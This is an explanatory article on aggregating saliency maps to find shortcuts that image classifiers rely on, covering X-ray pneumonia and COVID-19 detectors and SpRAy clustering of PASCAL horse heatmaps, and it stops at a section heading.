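# Aggregating saliency maps to find shortcuts that models rely on across large datasets

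## What a saliency map shows, and why reading maps one by one misses shortcuts

Image classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories, and they sometimes reach the right answer by relying on the wrong part of a picture. MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* opens with the example of a classifier that may correctly call a skin lesion cancerous because of an unrelated blip elsewhere on the clinical photograph. You can't tell this from the answer alone, but you can from a saliency map, an overlay that marks which parts of one input mattered to one decision of a model. If the map highlights the blip and not the lesion, something is wrong with the model even though its answer is correct.

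The blip is hypothetical, but it has real counterparts. Doctors mark suspicious moles with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma-detecting network approved as a medical device for the European market. They used three sets of images with 130 lesions each. The markings raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles and increased false alarms.

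A saliency map covers a single decision, while a dataset may hold thousands or millions of inputs. Researchers have therefore developed ways to aggregate many maps into a summary, a ranking, a set of groups or a short selection. They aim to reveal features that the model uses repeatedly but that nobody would notice, or take seriously, on one map.

### Four ways to compute a map

An attribution is a score for how much one input feature (a pixel, a word, a table column) contributed to one output of a model. A saliency map lays the attributions for one decision over the input, and for images it is usually called a heatmap. Of the many methods for computing attributions, four families recur in the work on aggregation, and they measure slightly different things.

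Gradient methods measure how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight indicates how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all. A bright pixel on the resulting map is one where a small change would shift the score a lot. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that this is slightly different from showing what produced the score. Suppose darkening an ink mark raises the score only up to a certain darkness, and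 the mark in the photograph is already past that point. The derivative there is zero, even though the mark contributed to the score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from a model's output, dividing it among the input pixels. Under the conservation rule in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), the relevance scores in each layer of the network must add up to the output, so the pixel scores do too. The basic formula divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the weight of the connection). Suppose the output is 4, and two hidden neurons, A and B, contributed 3 and 1 to it, so A receives a relevance of 3 and B receives 1. If a pixel on the ink mark contributed 4 to A and a pixel on the lesion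 contributed −1, those pixels get scores of 4 and −1. If two skin pixels each contributed 0.5 to B, each gets 0.5. The total is still 4. A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. However, several algorithms can satisfy the constraints that define LRP and still give different results. Bach and colleagues also construct a decomposition that obeys the conservation rule but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which is unrealistic for most problems.

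LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It first cuts an image into super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It then makes copies in which randomly chosen patches are grey, runs the model on every copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which patches were present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and only a limited number of patches can have nonzero weights. These weights are the attributions. The fit holds only near that one image, so a feature that matters across the dataset may not matter there, and vice versa. Some features also can't be expressed as patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, a decision that the presence or absence of any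 patch doesn't explain because the tone covers the whole picture.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are features, and a feature's value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to the ones before it, taken over all orders of the features. Suppose a lesion classifier outputs 0 with neither the lesion nor the ink mark, 0.2 with only the lesion, 0.6 with only the mark and 1.0 with both. The mark adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes after the lesion, so its value is 0.7. The lesion adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3, and the two values sum to 1.0. With M features, the change from adding a feature to a set S of other features has weight |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!.

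Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, group LIME, LRP and Shapley values as methods that explain a decision as a sum of feature effects. They prove that within this class only Shapley values meet three conditions. The effects, plus a base value for the case where no feature is known, must add up to the output. An absent feature must get a score of zero. A feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Calculating the values exactly requires considering every subset of features, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets. In practice, programs therefore approximate the values, often by assuming that features are independent of one another, which is not true of neighbouring pixels.

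### Right answers for the wrong reason

None of these methods can show whether a highlighted feature should matter. Judging this requires some knowledge of the task and a few distinctions.

An artefact is something in the data that does not belong to the subject, such as a watermark, a ruler beside a mole or a coloured patch. Most datasets contain some, and many do no harm. A shortcut is a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the setting where the model will be used. An artefact that the model ignores is therefore not a shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally distinguishes spurious correlations, which link the label to features irrelevant to the task, from shortcuts, which appear when a model bases its decisions on such features. Inspecting the data can reveal a spurious correlation,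 but only inspecting the model can show whether it relies on the feature involved.

Not every shortcut is an artefact. In the survey's running example, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from how the data was collected. But waterbirds also really do spend more time on water, and a lake in the background is a proper part of the picture. A model that goes by the background will still fail on a landbird photographed in front of a lake.

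Researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour when a model reaches right answers through a shortcut. Hans was a horse who seemed to understand questions and calculate. Closer examination showed that he was reading the questioner's face and body, and that he could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. His audience had judged him only on questions where those cues were present.

Machine-learning developers are in much the same position as that audience. They commonly split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, train the model on the first and report its accuracy on the second. A random split puts the artefact in both sets, with the same link to the label. If a mark predicts the correct label in 95% of the test images, a model that uses only the mark scores 95%. In a clinic where malignant and benign lesions are equally common and equally likely to have the mark,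 the same model scores 50%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. At least three rules would have worked, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Accuracy on images from the same source can't distinguish between these rules. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, performance dropped to random guessing, so the network had been using position. But running that test requires already suspecting position. In a collection of medical photographs, the possible shortcuts include ink, rulers, hair, lighting, camera type and things nobody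 has thought of. Saliency maps are attractive because they can suggest a shortcut that nobody has named beforehand.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

An analyst who reads a random sample of saliency maps can easily miss a shortcut that affects few inputs. Suppose the model relies on an artefact that appears in a share p of the inputs, and the analyst draws n maps at random from a large dataset. The probability that none of them shows the artefact is (1 − p)^n, which is about 61% for p = 1% and n = 50. At the same p, the analyst would need about 299 maps for a 95% chance of seeing the artefact at least once. For small p, the number needed for that 95% chance is roughly 3/p.

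| Share of inputs with the artefact | Chance that 50 random maps all miss it | Maps needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | about 8% | 59 |
| 1% | about 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 95% | 2,995 |

One per cent is a realistic figure. If a dataset has twenty classes of equal size and an artefact appears in a fifth of the pictures in one class, it appears in 1% of all the pictures. This is roughly the situation with the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on horse photographs.

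Sampling maps class by class works better, since 14 maps from the right class would give a 95% chance of seeing the artefact, but the analyst doesn't know beforehand which class that is. The ImageNet challenge data, on which Simonyan and colleagues trained their network, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Twenty maps per class would make 20,000 maps, which would take about 56 hours to read at ten seconds each and cover less than 2% of the images. Even then, if an artefact appears in only 1% of a class's images, twenty maps from that class would miss it about 82% of the time.

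These figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst recognises the artefact every time it appears. An analyst who notices it on only half of the maps that contain it would have to read 598 maps instead of 299. Some artefacts are also easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes of their dataset by hand and did not notice that their network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the borders to make each picture square. They found this only when they clustered the maps.

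If one map in fifty highlights an artefact, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.05% to nearly 11%. In a collection of 100,000 images, that means anywhere from about fifty affected images to more than ten thousand, so the analyst cannot tell whether the problem is negligible or serious enough to withdraw the model. The map also does not show whether the model depends on the artefact or only gives it some weight alongside the proper features. To find out, the analyst has to run an intervention test, which means adding or removing the artefact and measuring whether the output changes.

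In practice, people tend to pick which maps they look at, which is worse than drawing them at random. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) describes the analyst's choice as one between going through every input, which takes too long and is often infeasible, and an ad hoc selection, which is often biased. Someone who looks up the striking errors will not see the correct answers, where shortcuts are mostly hidden. Someone illustrating a paper will choose maps whose bright region sits neatly on the object. Boggust and colleagues examined a melanoma model with a dermatologist and remark that even random picks might have missed that the model kept relying on the background, and would not have shown how often it did.

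They also showed their tool to a researcher who had helped develop an attribution method for text and had once checked it by skimming a large file of beer reviews in no particular order. When the tool presented the same kind of material in groups, the researcher quickly noticed that the model sometimes predicted a good score for a beer's appearance from the word "beautiful" alone. The researcher also found reviews with incomplete or wrong annotations, which had never turned up in the earlier reading. This shows that an expert can miss things even in explanations from a method they helped develop, but it was one person in a 45-minute conversation with the tool's makers, so it does not measure how much grouping helps in general.

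### From single maps to many

In aggregation, a program processes the maps first, and people then examine the result. The operations differ in what they assume about the artefact. Averaging takes the mean of the maps at each pixel, which brings out anything that sits in the same place in many images. Clustering groups similar maps, which can separate out a minority of decisions that have an unusual basis. Ranking computes a number from the maps of each class and lists the most suspicious classes first. Sorting against annotations measures how far each map overlaps with the part of the input that people have marked as relevant, such as the outline of a lesion. Selecting picks a small, varied set of explanations for a person to read, and the related operation of tallying counts how often each word or table column receives a high score. Grouping by hidden features compares decisions by what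 is active inside the network, which helps when the artefact appears in a different place each time.

All of these methods work on attributions, so they inherit the attribution method's errors. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their tool's comparison with human annotations will be wrong where the saliency method does not accurately reflect the model's decision. How well an attribution reflects what the model computes is called faithfulness, as distinct from how plausible the attribution looks. Researchers can test faithfulness, for instance by planting a shortcut and checking whether the maps reveal it.

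Averaging saliency maps can reduce random errors, but not errors that the method makes in the same way every time. LIME, for example, works from a random sample of perturbed copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that fitting its explanations involves several sources of uncertainty. If such errors are independent from map to map, averaging 100 maps cuts them to a tenth. Repeated errors do not shrink, and a large dataset may only make them look more reliable. Patch-based maps of the retro classifier cannot single out the sepia tone, even if a million of them are averaged, clustered or tallied.

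## Averaging heatmaps of chest X-rays to find hospital markings

The simplest way to aggregate heatmaps is to average them pixel by pixel. If Rₙ(i, j) is the relevance at row i and column j of the n-th of N maps, the mean heatmap is

M(i, j) = (R₁(i, j) + R₂(i, j) + … + R_N(i, j)) / N

A position is bright in M if the model often uses evidence there. M is only informative if each position shows roughly the same thing in every image. In holiday photographs a face can be anywhere, so the average of many maps is a blur. Frontal chest X-rays are much more uniform because radiographers position patients in nearly the same way. The lungs fill the middle of the picture with the heart between them, and the corners are mostly empty except for the laterality marker, a metal token or printed letter that identifies the patient's left or right side. There is no medical reason for a pneumonia model to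 rely on the corners, so a bright corner in M is suspicious.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network trained on one hospital's X-rays works on another's. They had 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient care network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They attribute the high rate at Mount Sinai partly to its many inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly to a more liberal labelling procedure.

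They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained at NIH reached 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. One trained at Mount Sinai reached 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. Neither did significantly worse on Indiana images than on new images from its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those estimates are imprecise. A network trained on images from both hospitals had the highest AUC, 0.931, on new images from the two combined, but reached only 0.815 on Indiana images.

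That 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The extra performance comes from pairs of images from different hospitals. Going by the overall rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set are from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images are from NIH. So in about 73% of pairs, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and a model that can identify the hospital will rank the pair correctly without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861.

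A network trained to tell the hospitals apart recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.59%).

To find out which parts of the picture gave the hospital away, Zech and colleagues averaged heatmaps of this hospital-naming network. They used activation maps, which take their values from the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has shrunk to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell they applied the network's final weights to that cell's activations alone. This gives one score Y per hospital, and a standard formula turns the three scores into a probability that the image came from NIH:

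P(NIH) = exp(Y_NIH) / (exp(Y_NIH) + exp(Y_MountSinai) + exp(Y_Indiana))

They then averaged these probabilities, cell by cell, over 100 NIH test images. The corners contributed especially strongly, but much of the rest of the grid was also bright. In a typical image, 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells.

Zech and colleagues went back to single images to find out what was in the corners, since the mean map does not show it. The single-image heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field of view. The researchers had to change the calculation to make the token visible, because probabilities flatten out near 1. When only one other hospital has a score high enough to matter, a cell whose NIH score is 3 higher gets a probability of about 95%, and one whose NIH score is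 10 higher gets 99.995%, which looks almost the same on a map. For the single images, they subtracted the other hospitals' scores from the NIH score and removed the average over the grid, which left only the most influential cells.

The brightness outside the corners suggests that a model could still tell the hospitals apart if the tokens were covered. Zech and colleagues suspect subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their images. However, the earlier layers combine neighbouring positions, so each cell's activations also depend on pixels outside its own square, and a cell over a lung may be bright partly because of something nearer the edge.

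A bigger gap in the evidence is that the averaged maps come from the network that identifies hospitals, so they show that the corners reveal the hospital but not that the pneumonia detector uses them. Zech and colleagues investigated that link in a different experiment, using five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changed how the cases were split between the hospitals.

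| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at each training hospital, the network did about equally well on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on images from the training hospitals, and in every group with unequal rates it did significantly worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that pneumonia detectors use the hospital as a cue when it improves their predictions. It is a plausible guess that they identify the hospital from the corner token, but nobody in this study removed the token and measured the pneumonia score again.

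### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on datasets that combined one source of only negative X-rays with another that supplied the positives. Almost any difference between the two sources then predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built detectors the same way to see what they learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset joined 112,120 NIH images, all negative, to 408 images, most of them positive, from an online repository that collected them from scientific publications and other websites. To make the second dataset fairer, they took both parts from the same region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital in Valencia and 1,596 images from the regional hospital system's COVID-19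 collection.

The detector trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset but 0.76 on the second, so it kept only about half of its margin over guessing. Training on the second, supposedly fairer dataset did not help, as that detector's AUC fell from 0.995 on images from the same dataset to 0.70 on the first. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

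They then computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which adds up the gradients as the input changes step by step from a reference image into the X-ray being explained, and averages the result over many reference images. Each map still explains only one decision. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many highlighted laterality markers, which differed in style between the sources, and some highlighted arrows and other annotations found only in images from the online repository. The maps also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the shoulders, probably because of differences in the patients' position and the direction of the X-ray beam.

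None of these findings comes from a mean heatmap. For the laterality markers, DeGrave and colleagues drew 100 X-rays at random from each dataset and counted by hand how many had a marker that the map highlighted, a marker that it missed, or no marker. For the diaphragm and the other regions, the evidence consists of individual maps. They printed fifteen from each of the four repositories that made up the datasets.

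The averages in the study are of the X-rays themselves, not of heatmaps, with one for each repository. They show that markers and borders differ systematically between the sources. This is a spurious correlation in the data, but it is not yet evidence that a model relies on it. Checking the data before training is still worthwhile. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists patient positioning and text annotations among the unintended predictors that have held back clinically useful models. It offers tools that screen large collections and suggest which images a person should review.

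As a second method, DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network alters images and another is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. They trained one GAN to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. The training also required an image put through both changes to return to its original form, which discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the two groups. The GANs changed the opacity of the lungs, which is medically sensible, but they also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations and altered the borders.

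On their own, the GAN-altered images only show how the two groups of images differ. To test whether the detectors used those differences, DeGrave and colleagues ran the altered images through the detectors and scored the results against the original labels. The AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14, so the detectors now mostly ranked the images in the wrong order. The GANs had therefore changed most of what the detectors used. Since the GANs changed the lungs and the markers together, the test can't show how much the detectors relied on each.

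To test how much laterality markers affected a model's predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. The negative image's score, in log odds, rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%, so other features of the image, whether signs of disease or not, also supported the positive prediction. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. In a similar test, they copied the shoulders of a negative X-ray to its top corners, where positive images tended to have them, and the score rose from −11.24 to −4.77.

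These effects are large, but they were measured on very few images. The comparison with random patches shows that the marker matters more than other parts of the same X-ray, but not how many other X-rays would have the same effect. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that an AI system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

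Testing at outside hospitals won't catch every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on outside data. If one sex is more often positive at both the training and outside hospitals, a detector can use sex as a shortcut without performing worse on the outside data.

### What a mean heatmap hides

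Suppose an artefact appears in 5 of every 100 images and gets a relevance of 1 wherever it appears. If it always sits in one corner, the mean relevance there is 5/100 = 0.05. If it appears equally often at 25 different positions, the mean at each position is only 0.05/25 = 0.002, even though the model relies on the artefact just as much.

Whether a mean relevance of 0.05 is visible depends on how much the rest of the maps vary. If the relevance at each position otherwise varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 maps has a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. The fixed artefact is then 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the moving one only 0.1. Raising the moving artefact to 2.5 would take 625 times as many maps, or 62,500. Even this would not help much, because all 25 positions would be brighter by the same small amount, leaving no bright spot.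 Grouping decisions by hidden features works better when an artefact moves around.

A fixed artefact can also disappear from the average when other features are relevant in more images. Suppose the corner has a relevance of 1 in the five images out of a hundred that contain the artefact, and the lungs have a relevance of 0.3 in every image. The lungs will be six times as bright as the corner in the average map, even if the corner determines the model's prediction in those five images. Averaging over smaller groups helps. If all five images come from a hospital that supplied ten of the hundred, the corner's mean over that hospital's maps is 0.5. But the analyst has to know the groups. When one class contains several unknown strategies, clustering the maps first can separate them.

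Averaging can also hide a marker that raises the score in some images and lowers it in others. In DeGrave and colleagues' test, one style of marker pushed the score up and the other pushed it down. If 50 of 100 images have a marker with relevance 1 in a certain corner and the other 50 have one with relevance −1 in the same corner, the mean is (50 × 1 + 50 × (−1))/100 = 0. The model appears to ignore the corner, although it matters in every image. Averaging the absolute values gives 1 instead of 0, but it also stops random noise from cancelling. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2, the average absolute value is about 0.16 however many maps are averaged, which is enough to hide an artefact that averages 0.05. When the sign goes with the label, as it would here if each marker style belonged to one class, it is better to average each class separately, which gives means of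 1 and −1.

Some shortcuts have no particular location in the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays at Mount Sinai, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Distinctive text on those images could have shown up in a corner of a mean heatmap, but the inversion affects every pixel. The researchers found the reason by looking through the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a similar case in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Networks built to respond to a single property could separate COVIDx's positive images from its negative ones by sharpness and by contrast. The same networks detected no such shortcuts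 in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Pretrained models and a different kind of average

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers (a representation), and train only a small classifier on top. A shortcut in the representation can then pass into every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models trained without task labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

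Their X-ray experiment used PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. They combined NIH images, all negative, with positive and negative images from the online COVID-19 repository that DeGrave and colleagues had also used. A classifier on top of PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the repository's images, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it labeled 40% of the negative ones positive. The test set had only 25 such negative images, so this is about ten mistakes, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 21% to 61%.

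To see what the representation encoded, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. The similarity is the dot product of the two images' representations. BiLRP runs LRP on both images for each number in the representation and multiplies the results, which gives a score to every pair of pixels, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the high scores connected written annotations in the two images. This makes sense because CLIP models learn to match pictures to captions, and text inside a picture helps with that.

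This finding also comes from examples, here two pairs of X-rays. The repository's 342 positive images alone form 58,311 pairs, so spot checks cover an even smaller share of the material than they do with ordinary heatmaps. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test whether removing the annotations from the X-rays made the false positives go away. They did run an intervention test on ordinary photographs, where CLIP had relied on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks. Pasting the logo onto every truck image lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and removing the parts of the network that responded most to text brought it back to 85.0%.

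Kauffmann and colleagues do average explanations in another experiment, on models that detect manufacturing defects. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* had reported in 2020 that such models reach right answers for wrong reasons. D2Neighbors, the model in this experiment, scores a product photograph by its distance from the most similar photographs of intact products. Pixel heatmaps showed that it relied mostly on the actual defects but partly on irrelevant background. The team then split the relevance by spatial frequency, from broad shapes (low) to fine grain (high), and averaged it over all defective test images. The irrelevant evidence came mostly from the high frequencies.

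This average works even though the grain is spread across the whole picture. Defects and backgrounds differ from product to product, but a given frequency means the same thing in every photograph, so the maps line up by frequency but not by position. The finding also held up when Kauffmann and colleagues changed the data. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away fine grain, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. When they blurred the model's input so that it could no longer use the grain, its overall score barely changed between the two shrinking methods.

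## Clustering heatmaps of horse photographs that carry a source tag

Averaging heatmaps by group only works if the analyst already knows the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which finds groups by clustering the heatmaps, in their 2019 study of Clever Hans behaviour. Their main example is a classifier that recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

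### Two classifiers with almost the same score

The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images of objects from twenty classes, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that describes small patches of the grey-scale image, compares the descriptions with 256 prototypes learned from the training images, and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers. It does this for the whole image and for seven parts (three strips and four quarters), so the list also records roughly where things are. For each class, a linear model turns the list into a score. The other model was a deep neural network trained first to classify the much larger ImageNet collection and then trained further on PASCAL images.

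The benchmark uses average precision, which is 100% if the model gives every image with a horse a higher score than every image without one. The older Fisher vector classifier nearly matched the network on horses, with 80.45% to the network's 81.60%, but it was well behind on most other classes, such as sheep, where it reached 49.58% and the network 74.04%.

LRP heatmaps showed that the two models recognised horses in different ways. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. On some images, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the dataset and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse images, in both the training and test sets. The tagged images came from one online collection of horse photographs. Apparently nobody had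 noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been widely used for several years.

To test whether the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, the tag was edited out of a horse picture. The classifier no longer detected a horse, and the bright spot vanished from its heatmap while the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's output and heatmap barely changed. The tag was also added to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it found one after the tag was added. The tag was therefore necessary in the first image and sufficient in the second, although the meadow may have helped because it is a likely place for a horse.

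These tests used only a few images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues split the test set's horse images into tagged and untagged groups and measured the share of each that the models detected. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged images, while the network detected similar shares of both. This suggests that the tagged images are not simply easier, because then the network should have done better on them too.

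Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one model learned to use the tag. First, the Fisher vector classifier divides the image into parts, which lets it give extra weight to one corner. Second, its training set was small and not very diverse, whereas the network had already been trained on many ImageNet pictures of horse-like animals, including zebras and sorrel horses. They did not test these explanations separately. The models also differed in other ways, including input resolution, so the comparison doesn't show that deep networks can't learn to rely on such tags.

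### Relevance outside and inside the bounding box

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues first reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), where they also averaged each class's heatmaps over random samples of 47 to 177 images. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's mean heatmap was bright at the bottom left, while the network's was bright around the centre, where the horses usually are. Averaging works here because the tag is nearly always in the same place.

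They also measured how much each model relied on the surroundings of an object. PASCAL's annotators had drawn a bounding box, a tight rectangle, around every object. The outside-to-inside relevance ratio is

μ = (mean relevance per pixel outside the boxes) / (mean relevance per pixel inside the boxes)

The calculation uses only positive relevance. A ratio of 1 means that an average pixel outside the box counts as much as one inside it, and a low ratio means that the model mostly uses the object. These are some of the class averages:

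| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The highest value reflects a real problem, which is that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. Parts of the boats received negative relevance because they hid the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the classifier a picture of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against a boat and labelled the image "aeroplane". The water is a shortcut but not an artefact, like the lake behind a waterbird.

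The ratio would not have revealed the copyright tag, however. Horses rank only eighth among the Fisher vector classifier's twenty classes, behind classes such as sofas, chairs and potted plants. One reason they don't rank higher is that the ratio is averaged over the whole class. If it were 0.8 in the tagged fifth of the images and 0.3 in the rest, the average would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, the same as if every image had a ratio of 0.40. The tag also covers few pixels, so even very high relevance there adds little to the mean over everything outside the box.

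A high ratio also does not always indicate an artefact. The network's highest values are for chairs and sofas, which often appear together in cluttered living rooms, so it has learned to use one piece of furniture as evidence for another. The boxes are also imprecise. The box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky, and that sky counts as inside the box.

### From heatmaps to a graph

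SpRAy searches for groups of images that a model classifies on a similar basis, and it doesn't require bounding boxes. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran it separately on the test images of each class.

SpRAy begins by computing an LRP heatmap for every image in the class. The heatmaps differ in size and shape because the Fisher vector classifier accepts images of any dimensions. SpRAy therefore divides each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and sums the relevance in each cell (sum pooling), which turns every heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. This speeds up the later steps and means that two heatmaps still count as similar if they highlight spots a few pixels apart.

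SpRAy next builds a graph in which each map is a node linked to its k nearest neighbours, the k maps whose lists of numbers are most similar to its own. For n maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues set k = log(n). With the natural logarithm, a class of 300 images gives k ≈ 5.7, so SpRAy uses five or six nearest neighbours per map. Two maps are linked if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. The weight w_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise.

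Clustering by neighbours lets a group have any shape. Two maps that don't look much alike can end up in the same group because a chain of similar maps connects them.

To find the groups, SpRAy uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes are connected. The degree d_i of a map is the sum of the weights of its links. If D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and W is the matrix of weights, the Laplacian is

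L = D − W

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per map, that L only multiplies by a constant, and the constant is the eigenvalue. If we give each map i a number f_i, then

fᵀLf = sum over all links of w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

This sum measures how much the numbers differ between linked maps. For an eigenvector of length 1, it equals the eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue is zero only when linked maps have the same number. One eigenvalue is always zero, because every map can be given the same number. If the graph consists of two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number without increasing the sum, so a second eigenvalue is also zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

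### A toy case with six maps

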